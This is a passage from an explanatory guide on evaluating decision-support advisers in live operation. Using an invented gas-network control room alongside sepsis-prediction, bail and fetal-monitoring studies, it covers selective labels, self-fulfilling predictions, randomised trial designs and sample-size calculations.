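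A launch may also follow an unusually bad period, since that is when managers look for a remedy. Unaided operators in the invented room miss about 13 faults in an average month, but by chance alone the worst month of an ordinary year will have about 19. If the company switches on the adviser because of that month, misses will probably fall by nearly a third in the next month even if every operator ignores the advice. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An evaluator can detect it by plotting several years of results. The period just before the launch will stand out from the earlier ones, and most of the improvement will disappear with the longer record as the baseline.

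Better recording can make a good adviser look harmful. Suppose that before the launch the log included only half of the missed faults, 80 of the 160. A weekly review that finds every missed fault begins at the same time as the adviser, and the log now shows all 120. Recorded misses have risen by half, although actual misses have fallen by a quarter. An evaluator can check for this by counting faults reported through a route the launch did not change, such as telephone calls from people who smell gas. If those calls hold steady or fall while the log records more small faults, the recording has probably changed more than the network has.

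### Good results when operators agree

Evaluators also cannot measure the effect of the advice by comparing events on which operators followed it with events on which they overrode it. Suppose the invented operators ignore the advice completely, so that *D*(1) equals *D*(0) on every event and the effect is zero. Their decisions still agree with the advice on 34,304 events, and they are right on 99.4% of them. On the 5,696 events where they disagree, they are right only 32% of the time. A manager could truthfully report that decisions are excellent when operators agree with the adviser and poor when they don't, even though the advice had no effect.

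The gap arises because two usually reliable judges are rarely both wrong about the same case. Differences in difficulty produce a similar gap. The operator and the adviser tend to agree about clear signals, which the operator would have handled well alone, and to disagree about faint or contradictory ones, where any decision is more likely to be wrong.

An evaluator can recognise this error by checking whether the same gap appears when the adviser's recommendations are hidden. The bail trial allows the same check on the rate of agreement. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge could not see it and in 75.5% when the judge could. So the advice can explain about six percentage points of the agreement, and the other seventy would have occurred without it.

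### Outcomes that depend on the decision

A judge who demands cash bail does not learn whether the defendant would have offended if released without it. This is the problem of selective labels, in which the decision determines which potential outcome anyone can observe. Operating records likewise show *Y*(0) only for events that the operator dismissed. An operator who sends a crew to repair a small leak will not find out whether it would have caused a failure if left alone, even if the crew confirms that the leak was real.

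Accuracy figures drawn from such records depend on how someone fills in the missing outcomes. If a company treats every visit that finds a leak as necessary, operators who send crews to trivial leaks will look accurate. If it leaves those events out, it judges operators only on their dismissals. An evaluator should suspect selective labels whenever the outcome column is empty or contains a default entry for most events that received one of the two decisions.

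Ben-Michael and colleagues show that an evaluator can still measure the change in errors without knowing the error rates. Suppose 40,000 events are randomly assigned to have the advice hidden and another 40,000 to have it shown. Apart from chance, both sets contain the same number of events that would be harmless if dismissed, but nobody knows that number. The log does show how many events operators dismissed without a subsequent failure, which was 35,280 with the advice hidden and 36,260 with it shown.

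Both sets contain the same number of harmless events, so 980 more correct dismissals means 980 fewer needless actions. The evaluator knows the size of this fall, but not whether it was from 3,920 to 2,940 or from 5,000 to 4,020. The evaluator can count failures after dismissal directly, and they fall from 160 to 120. Calculating the change in needless actions this way requires both sets to have the same number of harmless events. Two successive years of ordinary operation may not, and then the unknown total does not cancel.

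### The successful alarm

An adviser can also appear to get worse because people act on its warnings. The invented adviser recommends "act" on 2,680 events a year, of which 720 are real faults. If nobody responded, a failure would follow 26.9% of these recommendations. Operators who follow half of the advice they disagree with act on 648 of the 720 faults and prevent those failures. The other 72 faults still lead to failures, so a failure follows 2.7% of the recommendations. A manager who mistook this percentage for the adviser's accuracy would conclude that its accuracy had fallen to a tenth of what it was, although the adviser flags the same events.

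The advice causes only part of that fall. If it were hidden, operators would still act on 576 of the 720 faults. The other 144 would lead to failures, so failures would follow 5.4% of the hidden recommendations. The operators' own actions therefore account for the fall from 26.9% to 5.4%, and the advice accounts for the further fall to 2.7%.

Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, describe the same problem in hospitals. A model warns that a patient's blood pressure will collapse within six hours, doctors give fluids and a steroid, and the pressure holds. In the records, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. Balcarcel and colleagues point out that models whose warnings lead to the most successful treatment may therefore have the lowest measured accuracy.

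Retraining the adviser on these records could bring the failures back. If missing a fault is as bad as 20 needless visits, an event is worth acting on when the chance of a fault is above one in 21, or 4.8%. An adviser retrained on last year's failures would estimate the risk of the flagged events at 2.7%, so it would recommend dismissing all of them.

The company can avoid this by recording the faults crews find as well as the failures. Crews find 648 real faults, and the other 72 show up as failures. Together they again make up 26.9% of the "act" recommendations. The company needs both counts because 37.5% of the 1,726 flagged events that operators act on are real faults, compared with 7.5% of the 954 they dismiss. If failures after "act" recommendations become rarer while the combined share holds steady, the alarm is working. If the adviser had deteriorated, crews would also be finding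 fewer faults.

### Predictions that people make come true

The opposite case is more dangerous, because it makes a harmful adviser appear accurate. In an example that van Amsterdam and colleagues constructed from realistic medical assumptions, a hospital wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer, so it treats only those a model predicts will live longest. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours will die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it would have helped. Those patients then die even sooner, which makes the model better at distinguishing the two groups than it was before.

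The usual score for a model of this kind is the *AUC*, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen case with the outcome above a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Suppose the invented gas company maintains all 200 of its compressors, and 40 of the 100 old ones and 10 of the 100 newer ones fail each year. A model that predicts failure from age alone has an AUC of 0.70. The company then decides the old compressors are not worth maintaining and stops maintaining them, and 80 of them fail the next year. Total failures rise from 50 to 90 a year, and the model's AUC rises to 0.85.

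In the reverse case, a company that had maintained none of its compressors could start with the old ones because the model ranks them as riskier. If maintenance makes no difference to the newer ones, failures would fall from 90 to 50 and the AUC would drop from 0.85 to 0.70. A company that withdrew any model whose AUC had dropped would withdraw this one, even though failures had fallen.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore reject the rule that a high AUC after launch is good and a low one is bad. They work out what a change in AUC means for each combination of earlier practice and type of outcome. Their results apply to a deliberately simple setting where everyone previously received the same treatment and the model adds one yes-or-no characteristic. Control room operators already respond differently to different events, so a control room cannot simply find its own case among these combinations.

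They also prove a result about *calibration*, the match between predicted and actual frequencies. If 30% of the cases with a predicted failure risk of 30% failed before the launch, and 30% still fail after people start acting on the predictions, those actions have not changed how often such cases fail. In the setting they study, a model that stays well calibrated after launch has either changed no decisions or changed only decisions that made no difference to the outcome. So if a vendor reports that predictions stayed just as accurate in live use, the product may have had no effect.

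Such prophecies also arise in existing medical practice. Mertens, King and colleagues (2021), in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, discuss coma patients whose doctors predict a poor outcome and therefore withdraw life support. The patients then die, as predicted. Some would have died anyway, but the record does not show which. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change the outcome from those that change only how it comes about, and argues that both hinder learning.

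Retraining can make the error permanent. Balcarcel and colleagues imagine a hospital that reserves an artificial lung for patients with at least a 10% chance of survival. A model estimates a transplant patient's chance at 9%, doctors withhold the lung, and the patient dies. After enough such cases, the retrained model puts similar patients' chance at zero, even if artificial lungs have improved.

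A control room's log can count a "dismiss" recommendation as correct when the fault was real but nobody found it. The invented adviser wrongly recommends dismissing 80 real faults, and operators who follow half of the advice they disagree with dismiss 48 of them. If half of those 48 are slow leaks that nobody ever finds, the log will contain 56 wrong "dismiss" recommendations instead of 80. The adviser's record therefore improves as operators question it less. Sending crews to inspect a small random sample of dismissed events would reveal the gap between the log and the actual faults.

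### Advisers that echo the operator

An adviser may be accurate because it picks up signs that the operator is already worried. The best evidence comes from predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, sells a model that repeatedly scores each patient's risk of sepsis. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) note in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* that the first version used antibiotics as a predictor. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the model could raise a patient's score because of the doctor's own suspicion.

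Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this mattered in 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They scored the model's predictions three times, with an earlier cut-off each time. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which suggested that staff were treating or testing for sepsis.

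| Predictions that Kamran and colleagues counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flags that were right |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All predictions up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the first sign of treatment or testing | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before staff showed any suspicion of sepsis, the model ranked patients no better than chance. About 5% of its flags were right, the same as flagging patients at random. In 84.8% of the sepsis cases, there were signs that staff had begun testing or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

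Some of the fall in the table would occur with any model, because earlier predictions use less information. Half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours of admission, which left few scores to count. That may also be why the last AUC fell slightly below 0.5. But this doesn't justify the figure of 0.87, which includes predictions made after the patient already had sepsis.

The usual way of timing sepsis makes it hard to notice when a warning only echoes clinicians' own judgment. *Sepsis-3*, a standard definition, combines organ damage with signs of infection. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of eight real cases and would have started antibiotics an average of 7.0 hours before the Sepsis-3 onset time. A warning four hours before that onset time counts as early, but it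 would come three hours after these clinicians would, on average, have started treatment. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the median warning time at two county emergency departments was zero minutes, even by the formal definition.

Designers can reduce echoing. Wong and colleagues tested the second version of Epic's model, released in 2022, on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 before patients met the Sepsis-3 criteria, and fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers excluded everything after the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. By August 2025, according to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations were using the new version, but more than 100 still had the old one.

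Doctors in that study saw the new version's alerts, which complicates the result. An alert may have prompted a doctor to order a culture, and the order would then count as the doctor's own recognition of sepsis, made after the prediction. The study's definition of sepsis also required a culture and antibiotics, so an alert could help cause a patient to be counted as having sepsis. Sepsis rates stayed close to their earlier levels at all four systems, which suggests that alerts did not add many cases this way.

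The answer also depends on what an evaluator takes as the first sign of suspicion. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the AUC for Sepsis-3 did not fall when the cut-off was the order for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell to 0.75 when the cut-off was the first lactate test. In a control room, an evaluator could use the moment an operator calls a crew, or apply a stricter test by using the earlier moment when the operator opens an extra pressure graph.

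Some designers deliberately build systems that echo the operator's judgment. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes the CONCERN system, which predicts deterioration from how nurses keep their records. It uses signs such as extra measurements at unusual hours, added comments and withheld medication. By its developers' calculation, a high-risk CONCERN score 48 hours before an emergency was about as informative as a high-risk score from two standard vital-sign systems six hours before. The 42-hour lead is only over the vital-sign systems, because CONCERN relies on concern the nurses already have.

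CONCERN can still be useful, because it passes the nurse's concern on to doctors who might not have heard about it. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) also found that nurses' behaviour added information to the vital signs. The study used data from intensive care units at 208 American hospitals to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. Flags were right 12% of the time when based on vital signs alone, 19% when based on charting frequency alone, and 26% when based on both. The combined model also found slightly more of the patients who deteriorated.

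A shift supervisor might therefore learn a lot from an adviser that detects an operator's unease, but the operator would learn nothing new. Relying on the adviser is also risky for the operator. An operator who takes its silence as reassurance will open fewer graphs, so the adviser will have fewer signs of suspicion to detect and will stay silent more often.

An adviser that mostly repeats what operators already notice can be as accurate as an independent one but add much less. The invented adviser flags 720 of the 800 faults, including 144 that unaided operators would miss. Suppose instead that it flagged all 640 faults that operators catch unaided and only 80 of the 160 they miss. It would still flag 720 faults, but the most it could add would fall from 144 catches to 80. An evaluator can check for this overlap before launch by scoring only the recommendations that precede the operator's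 first recorded sign of suspicion.

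## Choose how to randomise the advice in live operation

Comparing events with and without advice in operating records is misleading because the events also differ in other ways. An evaluator can remove those differences by running the adviser on every event, logging each recommendation, and using a random draw to decide whether operators see it. The two sets of events then contain the same mix of faults, storms and night shifts, apart from chance differences.

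The computer has to randomly choose whether to show the advice before anyone looks at the event. A supervisor who could choose would probably show the advice on the hard cases. The screen also has to distinguish "advice hidden for the trial" from "no fault flagged", or operators will take a blank to mean "dismiss".

### How randomisation deals with selective labels

In the earlier example, the evaluator could count 980 fewer needless actions even though selective labels hid the total. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive this result from the randomisation. Let *h* be the unknown share of events that would have been harmless if dismissed. Operators either dismiss such an event correctly (*C*) or act on it needlessly (*N*). Writing 0 for advice hidden and 1 for advice shown,

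*N*₀ + *C*₀ = *h* and *N*₁ + *C*₁ = *h*.

Randomisation makes *h* the same in both equations, apart from chance. Subtracting one from the other removes it:

*N*₁ − *N*₀ = *C*₀ − *C*₁.

The right-hand side involves only events that operators dismissed, and the log records what happened after those. (The 2025 journal version by Ben-Michael and colleagues prints this step with the sign reversed, though the theorem after it is correct.)

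An evaluator can combine the two kinds of error by giving each event a score. A dismissal followed by a failure scores 1, a correct dismissal scores −*w*, and any action scores 0, where *w* is the cost of a needless visit as a fraction of the cost of a missed fault. The average score with advice minus the average score without it is the change in the total cost of errors per event. In the invented gas-network control room, with 40,000 events under each condition and *w* = 1/20, the scores sum to −1,604 with the advice hidden and −1,693 with it shown. The advice prevents 40 missed faults and 980 needless visits, which are equivalent to another 49 missed faults, for a total of 89.

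People may disagree about *w*, so Ben-Michael and colleagues suggest reporting the values for which the trial's results support using the advice, support not using it, or are inconclusive. The invented operators who, when they disagree with the advice, follow all of the "act" advice and a quarter of the "dismiss" advice miss 128 fewer faults than they would without advice, but make 840 more needless visits. For them the advice is worth having if a missed fault is more than about 6.6 times as bad as a needless visit.

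The method doesn't require the evaluator to know what operators saw or why they decided as they did, because only the display of advice has to be random. But it scores every decision by what would have happened after a dismissal, so sending a crew to a pipe that will burst whatever the crew does counts as correct.

A trial can also show how much the advice improved the decisions it changed, without asking operators to decide before they see the advice. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, divide the improvement in outcomes by the rise in agreement with the adviser. The invented operators who follow half of the advice they disagree with make 1,020 fewer errors a year and agree with the adviser on 2,848 more events. That is about 36 fewer errors for every 100 decisions the advice changes. This assumes that seeing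 a recommendation never makes an operator do the opposite.

### Events, operators, shifts or control rooms

So far the draw has been for single events, but a company can also randomise larger units. The choice affects both what the trial measures and how long it takes.

| What the company randomises | What the trial measures | Main cost | How interference spoils it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each event | The effect of advice on operators who see it only some of the time | Operators must work with advice that comes and goes | Earlier advice changes how operators handle later events |
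| Each operator | The overall effect after weeks or months of use | There are few operators, and they differ in skill | Operators talk, see each other's screens and share repair crews |
| Each shift | The effect of advice on operators who have it on some shifts | The whole room must switch back and forth | Habits, and any loss of skill, carry over to the next shift |
| Each control room | The overall effect, including what operators pick up from one another | The trial needs many rooms | Rooms share staff or crews |
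| The date each room starts | The effect at various stages of use | The trial is long, and conditions change during it | Rooms still waiting hear about the advice and change their practice |

Randomising by event is the simplest way to get two comparable groups, since each operator contributes to both. But one leak can set off several pressure alarms. If the computer shows advice on the first alarm and hides it on the second, the operator has already seen advice about that leak. The evaluator can avoid this by randomising once for all alarms from the same stretch of pipe within, say, an hour.

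When the company randomises by operator, operators with and without advice may sit side by side. If an operator without advice overhears "it says act", they have received the recommendation, even though the computer recorded that they had not. Shared repair crews cause a less obvious problem. If the advice prevents needless visits, crews are free more often and also reach faults sooner for operators without advice. The trial then understates the benefit, because both groups have gained from the advice.

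Randomising by shift stops operators without advice from seeing it on a neighbour's screen, because everyone on duty works under the same condition. A fault dismissed at 5 a.m. may be discovered after the 7 a.m. handover, so the evaluator should assign each fault to the shift that received its first signal. Randomising whole control rooms avoids the problems caused by conversation, crews and handovers, if the rooms are separate enough.

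In a staggered introduction, every room eventually gets the advice, in random order. Managers may accept this more readily than a trial in which some rooms never get it. Because a mild winter could reduce faults everywhere, the evaluator has to compare rooms that have started with rooms that are still waiting, using data from the same dates. This is no longer possible once the last room has started. Some rooms can also have had the advice for a year when others have had it for a week, so a single average mixes experienced users with beginners.

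Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice published between January 2023 and June 2026. In 189 of them researchers randomised the people making decisions, in 52 they randomised individual decisions, and in 11 they randomised groups of people. Most of the others compared the same people before and after they received advice. Six of the 52 trials that randomised decisions switched the advice on and off in blocks, such as days, and two of the 11 that randomised groups introduced it at staggered dates. Researchers therefore have the least experience with these two designs, which suit a control room.

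### How a partial trial changes operators' behaviour

A trial that shows advice on half of the events may change how operators treat it. Raji and Liu describe this through an operator's *responsiveness*, the probability of following advice that conflicts with the operator's own judgement. They offer three models, in which responsiveness depends on what the operator has already seen:

- In the exposure model, it rises with the share of past events that came with advice.
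- In the capacity model, it falls as the screen shows more "high risk" recommendations, because people can respond to only so many.
- In the low-trust model, it falls as operators see more wrong recommendations.

For example, suppose two identical operators in the invented control room each handle 100 faults and would each miss 20 without advice. The advice could prevent 18 of these misses but could also cause 8 new ones. An operator with responsiveness *r* therefore misses 20 − 10*r* faults when the advice is on the screen.

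Suppose *r* is 0.1 plus 0.4 times the share of events shown with advice. If the company randomises by event, both operators see advice on half of the events and *r* is 0.3. They miss 17% of faults with advice and 20% without it, so the measured fall is 3 percentage points. If the company instead gives one operator advice on everything and the other none, *r* is 0.5 for the operator with advice, who misses 15% of faults, 5 points fewer than without advice. The company would get the same 5-point fall if it showed everyone advice on every event.

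The other two models produce the opposite error. With half the advice hidden, operators see half as many "act" recommendations and half as many mistakes, so they are more willing to follow the advice they see. The table assumes values that all give the same result under full deployment.

| Invented control room: responsiveness depends on | Responsiveness with advice on half of events | Responsiveness with advice on all events | Fall in missed faults found by randomising events | Fall under full deployment |
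|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exposure to advice | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3 points | 5 points |
| Number of "act" recommendations | 0.7 | 0.5 | 7 points | 5 points |
| Errors seen | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 points | 5 points |

All three could operate in the same room, and the evaluator would not know in advance which would have the largest effect. The low-trust model also requires operators to learn that the advice was wrong before they make their next decisions. In a gas network, they learn that an "act" recommendation was wrong when the crew finds nothing, but they may never learn that a "dismiss" recommendation was wrong. Their trust would therefore fall faster for "act" recommendations than for "dismiss" ones.

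Showing advice on only some events may also affect how operators handle the events where it is hidden. Raji and Liu suggest that people could infer patterns from the advice they see and apply them when they see none. An operator who learns that the adviser always flags a slow pressure drop at one valve can act on the next such drop without any recommendation. This narrows the difference between events with and without advice, so the comparison understates the advice's effect.

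An earlier analysis of the bail trial tested for such carry-over and found no sign that advice on one case affected later decisions. Raji and Liu reply that this test reshuffles the order of the cases but keeps the overall share with advice the same. After many cases, the share with advice so far is close to one-half in any order, so the test cannot detect a response to that share. A better test would show advice on different shares of events to different operators, for example none, half and all, and compare how they respond to the advice they see.

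Raji and Liu explored their proposed models of behaviour in simulations based on the bail data, not by observing judges in different trial designs. In one simulation, reassigning advice among imaginary judges changed the estimated effect on decisions up to tenfold for non-white women and hardly at all for white men. The size and direction of the error in a control room are therefore unknown.

### Overall, immediate, habituation and skilling effects

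Operators' responsiveness may also change over time, even if they see advice on every event. Wang and Baiocchi therefore define four effects by comparing operators' histories. The percentages below are invented rates of missed faults after a year.

| Invented control room | Advice hidden today | Advice shown today |
|---|---:|---:|
| Operator has never had advice before | 20% | 13% |
| Operator has had advice on every event until now | 22% | 15% |

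The *overall effect*, which Wang and Baiocchi call the global effect, compares having advice throughout with never having it (15 − 20 = −5 percentage points). The *immediate effect* compares seeing advice for the first time with never having it (13 − 20 = −7). The *habituation effect* compares being used to advice with seeing it for the first time (15 − 13 = +2). The *skilling effect* compares losing advice after long use with never having had it (22 − 20 = +2). Negative values mean fewer missed faults.

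The overall effect is always the sum of the immediate and habituation effects, because the result for the operator seeing advice for the first time cancels:

(15 − 20) = (13 − 20) + (15 − 13).

The two parts call for different responses. If advice does harm at first but helps later, operators need either a clearer display or practice on a simulator before they use the advice live. If it helps at first but less later, as in the table, operators may have started to accept it without checking or to ignore it. The four effects don't distinguish between these explanations. Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the operators. An evaluator could also check whether operators now follow more of the wrong advice or less of the right advice.

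The overall effect of advice can change because operators grow used to it or because the network develops faults that the adviser handles badly. The table shows an overall effect of −5 points after a year. If the effect was −7 points in the first week, before anyone had grown used to the advice, operators who first receive advice after a year can show which explanation is right. An effect of −5 points on them too would mean that the network has changed, while −7 points would mean that the operators who had advice all year have changed.

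The skilling effect matters when the adviser fails. In the table, an outage after a year raises missed faults from 15% to 22%, which is higher than the original 20%. Budzyń and colleagues were looking for such an effect in their endoscopists, but they had to compare different periods. A trial could instead compare randomly chosen operators on the same day.

Only 51 of the 274 trials in Wang and Baiocchi's review examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or persisted after the advice stopped. The count is approximate because an AI tool screened the papers and extracted the data, and one of the two researchers checked it and corrected many entries. The median number of decisions per person was 28, about a week's work for an operator in the invented control room, so many of these trials were probably too short to reveal much habituation.

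### Operators who gain or lose advice at staggered times

Wang and Baiocchi propose a *stepped double wedge* trial to measure all four effects. Some operators always have advice, some never do, and some gain it while others lose it at staggered times. With 24 operators and four quarters, the invented company could form eight groups of three.

| Three operators in each group | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 4 |
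|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always have advice | Shown | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Lose it in quarter 4 | Shown | Shown | Shown | Hidden |
| Lose it in quarter 3 | Shown | Shown | Hidden | Hidden |
| Lose it in quarter 2 | Shown | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |
| Gain it in quarter 2 | Hidden | Shown | Shown | Shown |
| Gain it in quarter 3 | Hidden | Hidden | Shown | Shown |
| Gain it in quarter 4 | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Shown |
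| Never have advice | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden | Hidden |

In quarter 3, six operators have always had advice, six have never had it, three have just gained it and three have just lost it. The overall effect is the difference between operators who have always had advice and those who have never had it. The immediate effect is the difference between those who have just gained it and those who have never had it. The habituation effect is the difference between those who have always had it and those who have just gained it. The skilling effect is the difference between those who have just lost it and those who have never had it. The remaining six operators switched in quarter 2, so the evaluator leaves them out of these comparisons.

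The evaluator would have too few faults to estimate the immediate effect reliably, because each operator handles only about eight in a quarter. If the invented percentages held, the evaluator would be comparing about ten misses in 50 faults without advice to about three in 25 with it, and chance could easily produce a difference that large. Quarters are also too long to isolate a first encounter, since an operator handles more than 400 events in that time. Shorter steps would help isolate it, but they would need more groups and leave fewer faults in each comparison.

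Wang and Baiocchi acknowledge that randomising by event gives a more precise estimate that may be wrong on average, while the double wedge gives one that is right on average but varies more from trial to trial. They simulated people who grow more inclined to agree with an adviser as they use it. If agreement rose by up to 20 percentage points, the double wedge estimated the overall effect more accurately once a trial had more than about 175 decision-makers. The threshold was about 833 for a rise of 10 points, and 3,678 for a rise of 5. On those figures, randomising by event would be better for a room with 24 operators if the overall effect were the only one of interest, but it would provide no direct way to measure the other three effects.

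The double wedge also assumes that operators do not influence one another. In a shared room, an operator who has just lost the advice could ask a colleague who still has it. Where this is likely, Wang and Baiocchi suggest assigning whole sites to the different schedules, which again multiplies the number of people needed.

### How many faults a trial needs

Suppose the company wants to detect a fall in missed faults from 20% to 15%. It accepts a 5% risk of declaring an effect when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size. If the faults are independent, the number needed in each arm (advice shown and advice hidden) is

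*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.20 − 0.15)² ≈ 900.

The first bracket contains the values from the normal curve for the 5% risk and the 80% chance. The second is the variation in the two groups, and the divisor is the square of the difference to be detected. Halving that difference would therefore roughly quadruple the number of faults needed.

With two arms of 900 faults each, the trial needs 1,800 faults. The room has 800 a year, so the trial would take about two years and three months even with every fault in the network included. If the advice works as hoped, hiding it on 900 faults would also mean about 45 more missed faults than showing it. The company could reduce the danger by leaving large pressure drops, where ruptures occur, out of the trial and handling them all the same way.

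That calculation suits randomisation by event, where each operator appears in both arms. Randomising by operator needs more faults, because a careful operator adds many good results to one arm and none to the other. Statisticians measure this with the *intra-cluster correlation*, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in outcomes that comes from differences between operators. With an average miss rate of 20%, even a ρ of 0.02 means that operators' own rates typically lie about 6 percentage points above or below the average.

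With *k* operators per arm and *m* faults per operator, the arm contains *km* faults but carries only as much information as

*km* ÷ (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. As *m* grows, this effective number approaches *k* ÷ ρ. With 12 operators per arm and ρ = 0.02, it can never exceed 12 ÷ 0.02 = 600, however long the trial runs.

| Invented control room, 12 operators per arm | Faults per arm | Effective number |
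|---|---:|---:|
| After 1 year | 400 | 243 |
| After 2 years | 800 | 346 |
| After 5 years | 2,000 | 464 |
| After 10 years | 4,000 | 523 |
| Limit | No limit | 600 |

Recording more faults measures the performance of these 24 operators more precisely, but it doesn't separate the effect of the advice from differences between the operators in each arm. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) gives a quick check. The trial is feasible only if *k*, the number of operators per arm, is greater than *n*ρ, where *n* is the number of faults needed per arm without clustering and ρ is the intracluster correlation. Here *n*ρ is 900 × 0.02 = 18, but the company has only 12 operators per arm, so the trial is not feasible.

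Hemming and colleagues suggest that a company in this position should accept less power or look for a larger effect. After one year, the invented trial would have about a 31% chance of detecting the fall in missed faults from 20% to 15%. Running it forever would raise the chance only to about 63%, and reaching 80% would require the advice to cut missed faults to about 14%. A one-year trial that found "no significant effect" would therefore provide very little evidence about whether the advice works.

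### Ways around the limit

In a crossover by shift, each operator would work some shifts with advice and others without. Lasting differences between operators would then largely cancel, and the number of faults needed would fall back towards 900 per arm. With three shifts a day, the room averages fewer than one fault per shift, so clustering within shifts would matter little except in storms. The formula above does not cover faults that cluster by both operator and storm, but an evaluator can simulate the trial many times and count how often it detects the effect. *Empirical Power and Sample Size Calculations for Cluster-Randomized and Cluster-Randomized Crossover Studies* uses this method to plan a trial with only eight employers' health plans to randomise, generating 500 artificial datasets for each set of assumptions.

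The crossover's weakness is that working under one condition can affect how operators perform under the next. Suppose alternating shifts erodes their skill as much as continuous use did in the table of four effects. They would miss 22% of faults on shifts without advice and 15% on shifts with it, so the trial would show a fall of 7 points, when the true overall effect is a fall of 5. The trial would overstate the benefit by 2 points because the advice had made unaided work worse. Switching every month instead of every shift, and excluding the first week after each switch, would give attention and routine time to settle but would not restore lost skill.

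More sites would solve the shortage of operators. A one-year trial with ρ = 0.02 needs about 45 operators per arm, which is nearly four rooms of the size in the invented example. The company should randomise operators within each room, so that every room has operators in both arms. Randomising whole rooms would prevent operators from passing on advice to the other arm, but the number of rooms would then limit the trial's power. *A priori postulated and real power in cluster randomized trials* calculates that with five groups per arm and a correlation above 0.019, no number of people per group gives 80% power to detect a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The fall from 20% to 15% is only about half that large, so ten control rooms would be enough only if the correlation within rooms were below about 0.0055. Using several sites also means including several networks, and an average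 over all of them may hide a room where the advice does harm.

The third possibility is to measure something more frequent than missed faults, namely correct dismissals, which show the change in needless actions. When the invented operators follow half of the advice they disagree with, correct dismissals rise from 88.2% to 90.7% of events. Randomising by event would detect this rise with about 2,500 events per arm, in six or seven weeks. Randomising by operator could never detect it if ρ were again 0.02, because the ceiling of 600 also applies to common events.

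Even with that limit, the company could detect a large change in an intermediate outcome. Suppose operators open the pressure and flow readings before 60% of dismissals when they have no advice and before 40% when they have it. About ten dismissals from each of the 24 operators would be enough to detect the fall. But operators who check less do not necessarily miss more faults, so the company would still not know whether the advice had done any harm.

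## What trials in live monitoring work have found

Maternity units see enough cases to complete a trial that would be impossible in a single gas-network control room. Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues randomised 47,062 women in labour at 24 units in the UK and Ireland between 2010 and 2013, and reported the results in *Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (2017). All the women were having continuous monitoring, in which staff watch a trace of the baby's heart rate for signs of oxygen shortage. This resembles an operator's work, but none of the trials described here measured outcomes in a power-grid, aviation or process-control room, so applying their results to one relies on analogy.

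### Alerts on fetal heart traces

Staff saw every woman's trace on the same system, but for half of the women, software called INFANT also classified the trace and showed blue, yellow or red alerts for mild, moderate or severe abnormalities. INFANT never recommended an action, so it was closer to an alarm than to a system that gives advice. The computer randomly assigned the women within each unit, and staff knew which women had the alerts.

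The researchers counted a poor outcome if the baby died, showed signs of brain injury, or spent at least 48 hours in a neonatal unit after being compromised at birth. Poor outcomes occurred in 172 of 23,263 babies with alerts and 171 of 23,351 without. The adjusted risk ratio was 1.01 (95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), so the alerts could have prevented up to about 18% of poor outcomes or added up to 25%. They almost certainly did not halve poor outcomes, which is the effect the trial was designed to detect.

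The trial gives much less information about deaths. Long admissions made up 291 of the 343 poor outcomes. Seven babies died in the group with alerts and six in the group without. Two years later, parents of about 7,000 surviving children answered a questionnaire, and the average development scores were nearly the same in both groups (98.0 with alerts and 97.2 without).

Brocklehurst and colleagues also recorded what staff did, which helps explain the result. After the trial, they ran INFANT on the traces from both groups to count the alerts that staff would have seen in the group without them. Yellow alerts were less frequent when staff could see them (0.35 an hour against 0.40). Staff who could see the alerts also took blood samples from the baby during labour slightly more often (10.3% of labours against 9.5%). The alerts seem to have changed care a little. But the median time from the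 last red alert to the birth was 58 minutes in both groups, so there is no sign that seeing red alerts led staff to deliver babies sooner.

Staff sometimes had good reason not to hurry. One of the researchers examined 473 traces with red alerts and judged the last red alert in each to be a valid concern in 58% of cases. In another 27%, the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat instead of the baby's.

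A panel also reviewed the care of 71 babies who had a poor outcome and whose blood showed severe oxygen shortage. It judged that poor care had probably contributed in 14 of 35 cases with alerts and 13 of 36 without. Most of these failures seemed to occur when staff had already recognised the abnormality and had to decide what to do about it, so an alert that only points out the abnormality could do little to prevent them.

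### Staff who worked in both groups

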